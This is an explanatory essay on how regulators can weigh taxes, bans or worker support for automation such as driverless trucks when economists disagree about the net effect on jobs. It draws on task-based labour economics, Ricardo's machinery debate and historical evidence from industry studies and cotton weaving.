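# Regulating innovation when its effect on jobs is unknown

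## What is the regulator being asked to decide?

New machines and software often take over one production step, a stage in making a good or service, and leave the other steps to people. Some workers lose their jobs, and other jobs may appear elsewhere because the product has become cheaper. An innovation's net employment effect is the number of jobs it creates across the whole economy minus the number it eliminates. Economists often cannot predict whether the effect will be positive or negative. Legislators and regulators may have to act anyway, because firms and unions press them to permit, tax or restrict the innovation.

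Driverless trucks are a current example. Their software automates driving, but moving freight also takes loading, unloading, dispatching and repair. Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill to tax every mile a truck travels without a driver. Supporters expect drivers to lose their work, while opponents expect cheaper freight to create work in warehouses, shops and factories. The economists who testify disagree about which effect is larger. The legislature cannot avoid choosing, because the trucks run untaxed if it does nothing.

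For years California was the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected that drivers would lose their jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that allow them. In August the California Teamsters, a union, sued to stop the department from enforcing those rules, which it called "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs. The union puts the number at around 400,000 people, according to *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026). That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit and doesn't subtract any work that cheaper freight might create. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports the industry's reply that driverless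 trucks can save lives and ease a shortage of drivers. If the shortage is real, some of the automated miles are miles that nobody was available to drive, so the trucks would displace fewer people than the mileage suggests.

### Economic regulation and safety regulation

The two sides in California tend to argue about crashes and jobs together, but it helps to separate them. Economic regulation consists of rules and taxes that govern prices, entry, output or the use of a technology for economic ends, such as protecting employment. A tax on driverless miles to keep drivers in work is one example. Safety regulation consists of rules meant to prevent injury, illness, death or environmental damage, such as a requirement that a driverless truck be able to stop within a set distance on a wet road.

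One rule can serve both safety and employment, as California's old prohibition did, but a rule's purpose determines which evidence matters. Crash records are relevant to the braking requirement but almost irrelevant to the tax. If a legislature writes a safety rule to protect jobs, the rule loses its justification once the trucks prove safe, regardless of what has happened to the drivers. The purpose also affects which general principles apply. The precautionary principle, which holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm, applies mainly to environmental and safety regulation.

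Legislatures also have economic instruments. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes four that employers would pay: a tax on robots, a tax on layoffs, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, and a surcharge for displaced workers (people who lose their jobs because the work is now done another way). Ramzanali worries that AI could shift income from wages to capital, which the law taxes more lightly. Because about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, the tax base could then shrink while the economy grows. A legislator could support such taxes for this reason without having a view on the net employment effect.

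### Jobs lost, jobs gained, and who loses

A legislator who does care about jobs may not know how many will be lost at the automated step, how many will appear at other steps of the same process or in unrelated trades, or who will bear the losses.

The net employment effect is the number of jobs added minus the number removed, which makes it harder to estimate than either total. In an invented example, economists agree that driverless trucks will remove between 300,000 and 500,000 jobs and that cheaper freight will add between 200,000 and 600,000. The net effect could then be anywhere from a loss of 300,000 jobs to a gain of 300,000. The economists have useful knowledge of both totals but still cannot tell the legislature whether employment will rise or fall.

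They can still tell the regulator who stands to lose. In every one of those scenarios the losers include long-haul drivers, who already work for known employers and live in known places. An official can identify them by finding out which step the software automates and who does it today. Many of the people who will hold the new jobs don't yet know they will, and counting those jobs would require predicting what shippers will do with their savings, what consumers will buy when goods cost less and where investors will put the profits.

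Even the easier case is not easy, because drivers who keep short local routes may see their wages fall as displaced long-haul drivers compete for the same work, and a roadside diner may close. Software that changes a few tasks in hundreds of occupations has no single group of losers like the truckers. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to cause more disruption within roles than across them. Berger is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, and just as confident that many workers will face falling wages and costly transitions even if the net effect is small. If that is right, a legislature that looks only at the net effect will miss most of the harm.

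The evidence so far does not show whether AI raises or lowers employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment by 0.7 percent on average over the next three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent at their firms. In a US Census Bureau survey of American businesses from the winter of 2025–26, reported in *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3 percent said AI had raised their total employment over the last six months, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and 95.7 percent saw no change.

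Neither survey measures a net employment effect. The Census figures are shares of firms, so a company that cut five thousand jobs counts the same as one that hired two people. A firm that lost customers to an automated rival may well report that AI did not change its headcount, and the survey cannot cover firms that have yet to be founded. About 18 percent of businesses were using AI when the Bureau asked, so most of any effect on jobs, positive or negative, was probably still to come.

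### Risk and deep uncertainty

Regulators routinely deal with unknown outcomes and have good tools for many of them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. With risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. With uncertainty, they do not know the distribution, generally because they cannot form such a group when the case is "in a high degree unique."

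Insuring workers in a known trade is a matter of risk. Suppose a fund covers 10,000 truck drivers against injury, and records show that about 2 percent of drivers are hurt each year. The fund can't predict which drivers will claim, but it can expect about 200 claims. If one driver's injury doesn't make another's more likely, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14. The fund can therefore expect between 172 and 228 claims in about 19 years out of 20, and it can set a premium on that basis. Knight called this grouping of cases consolidation, and it removes most of the uncertainty that each case carries alone.

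Pooling would not work if the same fund tried to insure the same drivers against losing their jobs to driverless trucks. The fund has no earlier cases of software taking over long-haul driving to draw on, and the history of other machines in other trades helps only if someone can say which cases are similar enough to count. A cheap and reliable driverless truck would also threaten all 10,000 drivers at about the same time, so the good years of some could not cover the bad years of others.

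Analysts now call the harder situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of the outcomes. The definition comes from robust decision-making, a set of methods that researchers associated with the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed for such choices. A "model" here is an account of how actions lead to consequences. Two economists may agree on every fact about the trucks and still use different models, because one expects lower freight rates to bring much more freight and the other expects hardly any. The main addition to Knight's account is disagreement, so a legislature that listens to both economists is in deep uncertainty even if each is completely confident.

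Putting a number on a hunch seems to work for one person acting on one opinion, but it works much less well for a legislature. Knight wrote that someone who faces a single, isolated decision expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials and then treats it like any other probability, so the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to what that person does. But if half the members of a legislature put the chance of a net loss of jobs at 20 percent and the other half at 80 percent, the average is 50 percent, a figure that no member believes and that hides their disagreement. This is why there is interest in robust policies, which do acceptably well in every plausible scenario and so do not need an agreed number.

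Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that people who make government decisions about using AI in public services may not know which outcomes are possible, which options they have or even where the problem begins and ends. Nordström does not expect time or new information to resolve this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty about jobs seems less severe. The possible outcomes are familiar, statistical offices count jobs every month, and part of the uncertainty is what Nordström calls factual, meaning that more information might remove it. But job counts can never directly show how many jobs there would have been without the innovation, so some disagreement is likely to remain even with more data.

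### The dispute over machinery

The question is about two hundred years old. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, the economist David Ricardo describes a view he had long held, now known as the compensation argument. Suppose a machine lets the same workers make four times as many stockings, but demand for stockings only doubles. The trade then needs only half its workers. The owners of the capital that paid the others still want a return on it, so they will hire the same quantity of labour to make "some other commodity", and everyone's wages will buy more because goods are cheaper. Ricardo could not say which trade would hire the displaced stocking workers. In a chapter added to the third edition in 1821, he withdrew the claim that such workers would necessarily find new work.

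Ricardo's counterexample is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. The workers produce £15,000 of goods a year, which replaces the wages and leaves £2,000 profit. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for wages instead of £13,000. His capital and profit are intact, but his demand for labour has fallen by more than half. Ricardo decided that the mistake had been to assume that gross income, the whole product, must rise whenever net income does. Marx, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, defines net income as the excess of the product over the part that replaces the capital laid out. Ricardo did not conclude that machines always hurt workers, because lower prices make it easier to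 save, and the savings become new capital that employs people again, perhaps all of them. Nor did he want the state to discourage machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. In 1830 the economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, allowed only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of wages: when building it takes labour away from making goods for workers, as in Ricardo's example, and when the machine itself uses up more of those goods than it produces. Even on this narrower view, the outcome depends on the particular machine.

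### The possible responses

A legislature that does not know those facts can leave the innovation alone and let employers and customers decide how far it spreads. It can also wait while it gathers evidence. For example, the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill that would make private employers report how AI is affecting the workforce. The legislature can slow the innovation down with a tax, a limit or a ban, as California did with large self-driving vehicles until April 2026. Or it can support workers whatever the innovation does to jobs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes one such bill, introduced by Senator Ron Wyden in October 2026, that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps.

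Real proposals often mix these. *Navigating AI's Impact on Labor* (Schenk, Kanepajs and Conrad, 2025) sets out four scenarios for labour demand, which differ in how many tasks AI displaces on balance and how much it raises productivity. It recommends both steering the technology toward better results for workers and helping workers adapt to bad ones. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill in Congress that has elements of both. The bill would tax tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies meter use of their models, to fund work in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

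A regulator that leaves an innovation alone also leaves it under existing taxes. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5 percent and the rate on software and equipment at 5 percent. The labour figure includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, so the gap would be smaller if those were counted as pay. With a gap near that size, a freight company may save money by replacing a driver with software even if the software costs at least as much as the driver before tax.

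## Why can a cheaper production step either add or remove jobs?

When a machine makes one production step cheaper, each unit of the product takes less labour, so the same output needs fewer workers. The product also gets cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and the extra units need labour at every step that people still perform. Jobs in the industry grow if making the extra units takes more labour than the machine saves on the original output.

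### A product with two steps

Suppose a product takes one hour of labour at step A and one hour at step B. An hour of labour costs 1, and competition keeps the price equal to the labour cost, so the product sells for 2. At that price customers buy one unit a day, which takes two hours of work. A machine then cuts the labour at step A from 1 hour to 0.2. The product now takes 1.2 hours of labour, so its price falls to 1.2.

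How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, daily sales become (2/1.2) raised to the power of the elasticity. Each unit sold needs 0.2 hours at A and one hour at B.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | Hours at A | Hours at B | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
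| Before the machine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 0.43 | 2.15 | 2.58 |

The same machine can cut total hours by 23 percent, leave them unchanged or raise them by 29 percent, depending only on how customers respond to the price. The dividing line is an elasticity of 1 because the price here consists entirely of wages, so workers earn everything customers spend on the product. At an elasticity of 1, that spending stays at 2.

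Hours at B rise in all three cases because B still takes an hour per unit and the firm sells more units. Hours at A fall in all three, and would return to their starting level only if the elasticity reached about 3.1. If A is driving a truck and B is loading and dispatching, drivers lose work even when the freight business needs more people overall. A driver can benefit from the growth only by moving to a job in loading or dispatch.

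The example omits the cost of the machine. Suppose the machine costs 0.7 per unit of output. The firm still buys it, since it replaces labour worth 0.8, but the price falls only from 2 to 1.9. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy 1.08 units and total hours drop from 2 to 1.30. The free machine would have raised them to 2.58. The elasticity would have to be about 10 to bring hours back to 2. Part of the 0.7 pays people who build and repair the machine. Their hours belong in the net employment effect, but they may work in another industry or another country.

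It also omits what customers do with the rest of their money. At an elasticity of 0.5, they spend 1.55 on the product, down from 2, which leaves 0.45. If they spend that on other goods whose price is also all wages, it pays for 0.45 hours of work, the same number that disappeared. At an elasticity of 1.5, they spend an extra 0.58 on the product and have to cut other purchases by that amount, so 0.58 hours disappear elsewhere. In an economy this simple, the net employment effect is zero at any elasticity. This is the compensation argument that Ricardo first accepted and then withdrew. It fails to the extent that customers hoard the money, buy imports, or buy things that machines make. So the elasticity of demand mainly determines whether one industry grows or shrinks, and a regulator who wants the net employment effect also has to track how spending changes in other industries.

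The example also assumes that wages stay fixed. At an elasticity of 1.5, step B needs more than twice its old hours. If people take years to learn step B, those hours will not be available soon. In the extreme case, B stays at one hour a day, so the firm can still sell only one unit, the price stays at 2, and total labour falls to 1.2 hours. The 0.8 that the machine saves goes to the workers at B as higher pay, or to the firm as profit. Step B is then a bottleneck, the step that limits how much, or how well, the whole process can produce.

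Bottlenecks also limit how cheap a product can get. With wages fixed, the price could not fall below 1 even if step A took no labour. In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) cites a calculation by Jones and Tonetti that applies the same reasoning to a whole economy. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI raised productivity in software without limit, and other kinds of work were poor substitutes for software, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent, because everything else would still take as much effort as before.

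### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks, and a production step may contain one or more of these. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate three effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect occurs when capital takes over tasks that people used to do, such as the 0.8 hours of work at step A. The productivity effect occurs when lower costs raise demand for the product and for other goods, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. The two-step example has no new tasks because it contains only steps A and B.

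In this framework, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, whereas automation can raise or lower it. In a later review, *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) shows that for a small wave of automation, an economist can summarise the technology with two quantities. One is the share of a group's work that machines take over. The other is the cost saving on that work, roughly the percentage difference between the cost of labour and the cost of the machine. The two can vary independently. In the example, the free machine and the one that costs 0.7 both displace 0.8 hours of labour per unit, but the free one saves the whole cost of that labour and the other saves an eighth of it.

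So-so automation displaces many workers but saves little, so it raises productivity too little to create much new demand for labour. The standard example is the self-checkout kiosk. In MIT News' *Study: Automation drives income inequality*, Acemoglu calls it "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device." The shop no longer pays a cashier, but most of the work remains because the shopper still has to scan and bag every item. An article from Brookings, an American research institute, cites an MIT task force report that describes the work as passing from cashiers to "amateur" customers, though the report says the kiosks probably raise productivity somewhat.

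Firms have no reason to avoid so-so automation, because any saving makes it worthwhile to them. In MIT Economics' *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Acemoglu argues that a firm can even cut its costs while lowering its productivity, for example by replacing well-paid staff with a system that does the job slightly worse. This is one reason to doubt that firms' decisions to automate will together produce a good result for workers.

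The label may not stay accurate for long, however. If the price of the machine in the example drops from 0.7 to 0.2 per unit, the product sells for 1.4, and at an elasticity of 1.5 total hours come to 2.05. The machine does the same task as before, but it now adds a little work instead of eliminating a third of it. A classification that was correct in the machine's first year would be wrong a few years later.

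New tasks are harder to foresee than either of the other effects. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that American statistical agencies did not recognise web designer as a job before 1990, social media manager before 2005 or data scientist before 2018. They expect AI to create new kinds of expert work too, but warn that it may come too slowly or be out of reach of the people who need it. New expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose expertise has become obsolete; former assembly workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

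Job growth at a firm that automates is also weak evidence about total employment. In the two-step example, suppose two firms each sell half a unit a day, using one hour of labor. One buys the free machine, charges 1.2 and takes all its rival's customers. At an elasticity of 0.5, it now sells 1.29 units and its employment rises from 1 hour to 1.55, but employment across the two firms falls from 2 hours to 1.55. Restrepo makes this point about studies that compare adopters with their competitors: in theory, adopters will expand relative to the others whether automation raises or lowers total employment.

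### Jobs in which each task affects the rest

In the two-step example, automating A only increases the amount of work at B. Many jobs are different, because a mistake in one task can spoil the others. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production in 1993 and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, and that the worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the remaining tasks and do them better, which they call the focus mechanism.

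Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. The quality of the finished good is the two task qualities multiplied together. A worker who divides the day equally achieves 0.5 on both tasks, so the good has a quality of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at quality 0.5, no better than the worker did, the worker can spend the whole day on the other task and achieve 1. The quality of the good then doubles to 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Even a machine of quality 0.25, half as good as the worker was at that task, would leave the quality of the good unchanged.

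Alex Imas's essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a general formula. A worker with productivity a who divides h hours equally among n tasks produces (ah/n)ⁿ. If the firm automates k of the tasks at quality θ, output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, because the same hours now cover fewer tasks. If the firm automates one task out of ten, the extra time multiplies the combined quality of the other nine by 2.58, so the machine needs to be only about 39 percent as good as the worker was to keep output from falling.

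Gans and Goldfarb derive three results from this set-up. One is that a firm cannot judge tasks separately, because automating one changes the return to automating the others. In the two-task job, a machine of quality 0.5 raises the product from 0.25 to 0.5 when it takes the first task. If an identical machine also takes the second task, the product falls back to 0.25.

Another result is that firms automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the product's value is the quality of one task multiplied by the quality of the other. The worker does a task perfectly and costs 0.2, while machines are free. With machines of quality 0.7, the firm earns 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.50 if it keeps the worker on one task and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it automates both, so it keeps the worker. At quality 0.75, it earns 0.55 with the worker and about 0.56 without, so it dismisses the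 worker. In more complicated jobs, automating several tasks may be profitable only if the firm automates them together.

They also find that labour income can rise when a firm automates part of a job. As long as no machine can do the second task, the product is worthless without the worker. Its value has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, so the worker has a claim to higher pay. That claim weakens once a machine can also do the second task. If machines of quality 0.9 do both tasks, the product is worth 0.81, and having a person do one of them adds only 0.09.

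Autor makes a similar comparison for the whole economy by asking whether workers would be missed if they stayed at home. As long as some tasks need people, those tasks are bottlenecks, and the value of an extra hour of work grows as fast as total output. If machines could do every task, an hour of human work would be worth only the computing it saved, and that value would stay constant however rich the economy became. There would still be plenty of work, but total output would barely depend on whether people did it.

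The focus mechanism depends on the strong assumption that quality keeps rising with the time a worker spends. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may develop a better strategy for the client, but a proofreader who has already found every error can't improve the text by spending another hour on it. If the extra time does not improve the product, the firm can have each worker serve more customers, and whether it keeps all its workers again depends on the elasticity of demand. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans expects the mechanism to matter in professional services, medicine and management, where judgement can remain the bottleneck, and expects more direct displacement in clerical work.

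### Why exposure scores do not count lost jobs

The O-ring model undermines the popular practice of forecasting job losses from exposure scores, which measure the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Imas's essay cites the best-known estimate, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who found that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 percent. They counted a task as exposed if access to such a model would at least halve the time it takes. They stated clearly that exposure is not displacement, but many readers have equated the two.

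Gans and Goldfarb object to the linear formula that exposure indices use to add up task-level risks, which makes a job with half its tasks exposed look like half a job lost. In the two-task example, automating half the tasks left one person employed all day on a product twice as good. If tasks depend on each other in this way, the indices overstate displacement. Gans and Goldfarb would instead look at where the bottlenecks are and how automation reallocates workers' time around them.

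Exposure scores can also understate the danger to a job with few tasks. Imas's essay contrasts a management consultant, who does research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives while others load and plan. The consultant scores higher on exposure to AI, but a firm that automates the consultant's slides still needs the consultant, while a firm that automates driving no longer needs the driver. The second firm therefore gains more from automation, just as a firm would gain more from spending 10 million dollars to automate the last human task in a job than to automate one of twenty. The contrast is persuasive for drivers who only drive. Drivers who also secure loads, deal with customers and handle breakdowns have more tasks than the essay assumes, and a freight company that automated driving would still need someone to do the rest.

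### Chains of neighbouring steps

A list of tasks also omits the order in which people do them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order matters when people have to check AI's output. A person has to check the result of any step that AI does alone, but if AI does several adjacent steps, which the paper calls a chain, the person needs to check only the last one. Each added step makes the chain less likely to succeed, and the AI has to start again after a failure, but the person still checks only once per attempt.

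In one example, a worker would need 25 units of time for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. AI succeeds at these steps 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time, and checking each attempt would take 25, 3.5 and 4 units. Considered separately, the first two steps are faster by hand. The third is faster with AI, because checking takes 4/0.9, or about 4.4 units on average after allowing for failures. The total is 35.4 units. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the worker checks only the final output. The chain succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26 percent, so the worker needs almost four checks on average. At 4 units each, they take 15.6 units. The firm gives AI the middle step even though AI usually fails at it, because returning that step to a person would break the chain.

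The order of the steps can determine whether a firm uses AI at all, even though it would not change an exposure score. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, every step is cheapest by hand and the total cost is 28 units. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI does them as a chain and the total cost falls to about 24.

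In their model, a firm's use of AI can also change suddenly. One example has an easy step and a hard step, with AI quality measured from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives it only the easy step between 0.5 and about 0.92, and has it do both steps as a chain above that. A regulator who watched AI improve from 0.6 to 0.9 would see costs fall gradually while people kept doing the hard step, and would have little warning of the change at about 0.92.

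To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues needed to know the order of tasks, which O*NET, the main American database of occupations, does not record. They used descriptions of business processes that practitioners had put in order, and had a language model order the tasks in O*NET. The steps done by AI occur in consecutive blocks far more often than they would by chance. Similar steps are more likely to be done by AI in workflows where AI also does the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of steps exposed to AI, those with more scattered exposed steps use AI for fewer of them. These are correlations, but comparing similar steps across workflows helps rule out the explanation that AI does neighbouring steps merely because they are alike. The study covers which steps firms give to AI and how costs respond. The effect of AI on the number of jobs still depends on how much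 more customers buy.

### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

Automation affects who can do a job as well as the demand for labour. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, divide the tasks of an occupation into expert ones, which require special knowledge or training, and inexpert ones, which nearly anyone can do. A worker must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If software automates the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it automates the inexpert tasks, the job becomes more demanding and fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls.

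They compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problem-solving. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Software also took over the skilled part of inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and stocking. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A regulator who counted only jobs would have judged the software good for inventory clerks, including those who had held the job in 1980 and now earned less.

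The number of tasks has a separate effect. Autor and Thompson find that, among 303 occupations, those that gained tasks gained workers and those that lost tasks lost workers. They conclude that a change in the number of tasks acts like a shift in labour demand, and a change in the expertise required acts like a shift in labour supply. In lecture slides also called *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) imagine an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks are the expert ones, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. If they are the inexpert ones, wages rise and employment stays level or falls. An exposure score would be 25 percent in both cases.

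Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports Autor's account of taxi driving, which once required knowing the streets and where to find passengers. Ride-hailing software made that knowledge unnecessary, and the number of drivers more than doubled while their wages stagnated. Driverless software would instead remove the driving, leaving no job for newcomers to enter.

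The two-step example is most sensitive to the elasticity of demand, which is a weak point in Autor and Thompson's theory. They assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, which rules out cases where productivity rises but customers have no use for the extra output. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for that reason, and not because too few people qualified. The figures for that occupation fit either explanation. The pattern across hundreds of occupations is better evidence for the theory, but it shows relative changes between occupations, not the net effect on employment. Their measure of expertise is also indirect, because it rates a task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are.

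Firms can also change which tasks make up a job. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how tasks are grouped into jobs. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has standardised connections to the work around it, and may widen the job if running the machine requires knowledge of the context. Gans also finds that a rule protecting an existing bundle of tasks can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. A legislature that wrote such a rule to protect ordinary workers could therefore protect specialists instead.

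### What a regulator would need to know

Officials can measure some of the relevant quantities before anyone adopts the technology. Payroll records and time-use surveys can show who performs the step, how many hours it takes and what else those people do. A trial can show how much labour the machine saves, and the machine's price is known, although both may change quickly. Officials can also find out how long people take to train for the remaining steps and whether licensing rules restrict entry, which indicates whether those steps will become bottlenecks. They can observe the order of the work too, which O*NET does not record.

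Officials can estimate the expertise that remaining tasks will require if they know which tasks will be automated. Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost every routine task it had in 1977. That calculation predicted how wages changed over the next four decades. They knew that computers would automate routine tasks, but nobody has an equally reliable rule for which tasks AI will automate.

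Economists can estimate the elasticity of demand from how customers responded to past price changes, but most of those changes were much smaller than the 40 percent fall in the two-step example, and customers may respond differently to a price they have never seen. If a regulator knew everything else about that example, but knew only that the elasticity was between 0.5 and 1.5, the possible effect on hours would range from a 23 percent loss to a 29 percent gain.

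Other effects can be observed only after firms adopt the technology, including whether workers use freed time to improve quality, how firms redesign jobs, where customers spend what they save and which new tasks appear. Gans recommends collecting data on how workers divide their time among tasks before and after adoption, the quality of the remaining work, vacancies for new specialist roles and workers' own reports of how hard they work. The data from before adoption are the most urgent to collect, because researchers cannot time the old way of working once a firm has reorganised.

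## What happened to jobs when single steps were automated?

Machines have been taking over single production steps for more than two centuries, so there is historical evidence to test the theory against. It includes both job gains and job losses, sometimes in the same trade a few decades apart. Results for the same machine can also differ depending on whether researchers count jobs in a firm, its industry or the national economy.

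### Twenty-eight industries from 1970 to 2007

In the widest study, *Is Automation Labor-Displacing*, Autor and Salomons (2018) followed 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the part of an industry's output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. For each industry, they used the average figure for the same industry in the other countries, so progress in chemicals elsewhere stands in for German progress in chemicals. The industry's own figure would have been misleading because it is calculated using labour's share of income, one of the things they wanted to explain. They allowed five years for the effects to appear.

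Progress in one industry can change employment in that industry, in the industries it buys from and sells to, and across the whole economy as people spend their higher incomes. It can also change labour's share of national income by shifting activity between industries that pay out much of their income as wages and those that pay out little. The table gives the estimated average effect per year in log points. For changes this small, a log point is about one percent.

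| Channel | Employment | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry that became more productive | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Through higher demand across the economy | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Through shifts between industries | not applicable | −0.05 |
| Net | +0.48 | −0.27 |

Over 37 years, the losses in the first row add up to about 8 percent of employment, and the net gain to nearly a fifth. A one percent rise in an industry's productivity went with a fall of about 0.8 percent in its employment relative to other industries, or about 0.4 percent when Autor and Salomons compared only industries in the same broad sector. Customers bought more of the cheaper product, but not enough for the industry to keep all its workers.

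The largest job gain was in customer industries. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance, and transport and storage contributed much of it, because they sell to many service industries, which employ a lot of people. Transport and storage also contributed heavily to the job losses in the first row. Opponents of a tax on driverless trucks are relying on this combination of losses and gains among customers.

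Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way, since every channel reduced it. The estimates imply that it fell from about 67 percent to about 61 percent over the period. More people had jobs, but the owners of capital received a growing part of what they produced. The pattern was absent in the 1970s and appeared in the 1980s. Autor and Salomons could not explain why labour's share then fell even faster in the 2000s.

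Total factor productivity includes every kind of progress, so the study can't separate automation from better management or from tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. The estimate for economy-wide demand is also open to doubt. It rests on the finding that an industry's employment grew by about 0.6 percent when the rest of the country's economy grew by one percent, but output and hiring rise together in any boom, whatever caused it.

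Lakkineni (2025), in *Innovations and Work*, repeated the analysis for 27 industries in 12 countries from 1995 to 2020. Again, jobs disappeared in the industries that became more productive and labour's share fell, but the net gain in employment was much smaller. Lakkineni suggests that newer technologies such as robotics and AI may create less work elsewhere than older ones did.

Differences in method could account for much of the gap. Lakkineni's estimate of the gain among customers is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the gain from economy-wide demand vanished after adding controls for each country in each year. Autor and Salomons had left out such controls because they would remove the effect being studied, a rise in employment across a whole country at once. Their estimate may therefore include booms that have nothing to do with technology, but adding the controls leaves little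 to measure. The loss in the automating industry is therefore much better established than the gain elsewhere.

### Spinning and weaving

Averages across 28 industries don't show the order in which gains and losses arrive, which mattered a great deal in cloth-making. Before machines, one weaver could use the yarn of several spinners, so yarn was the bottleneck. Harold Catling estimated in *The Spinning Mule* (1970) that Indian hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut that to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered mules cut it to about 300 by 1795.

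A great many women had earned money by spinning at home, and spinning machines destroyed that work. But the machines also made yarn cheap and plentiful for weavers, who still worked by hand and now had more orders than they could fill. William Radcliffe, a cotton manufacturer of the time, called the years from 1788 to 1803 "the golden age of this great trade."

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but decades passed before such looms worked well enough to replace many people. George Henry Wood's *The History of Wages in the Cotton Trade* (1910) gives estimates of how many people worked in the British cotton industry:

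| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 274,000 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 185,000 | 425,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 331,000 | 374,000 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 427,000 | 437,000 |

The industry employed slightly more people in 1860 than in 1830, although handloom weaving had almost disappeared. Few of the weavers can have felt compensated by this, because the mills hired many women and children and were unlikely to take on a fifty-year-old weaver.

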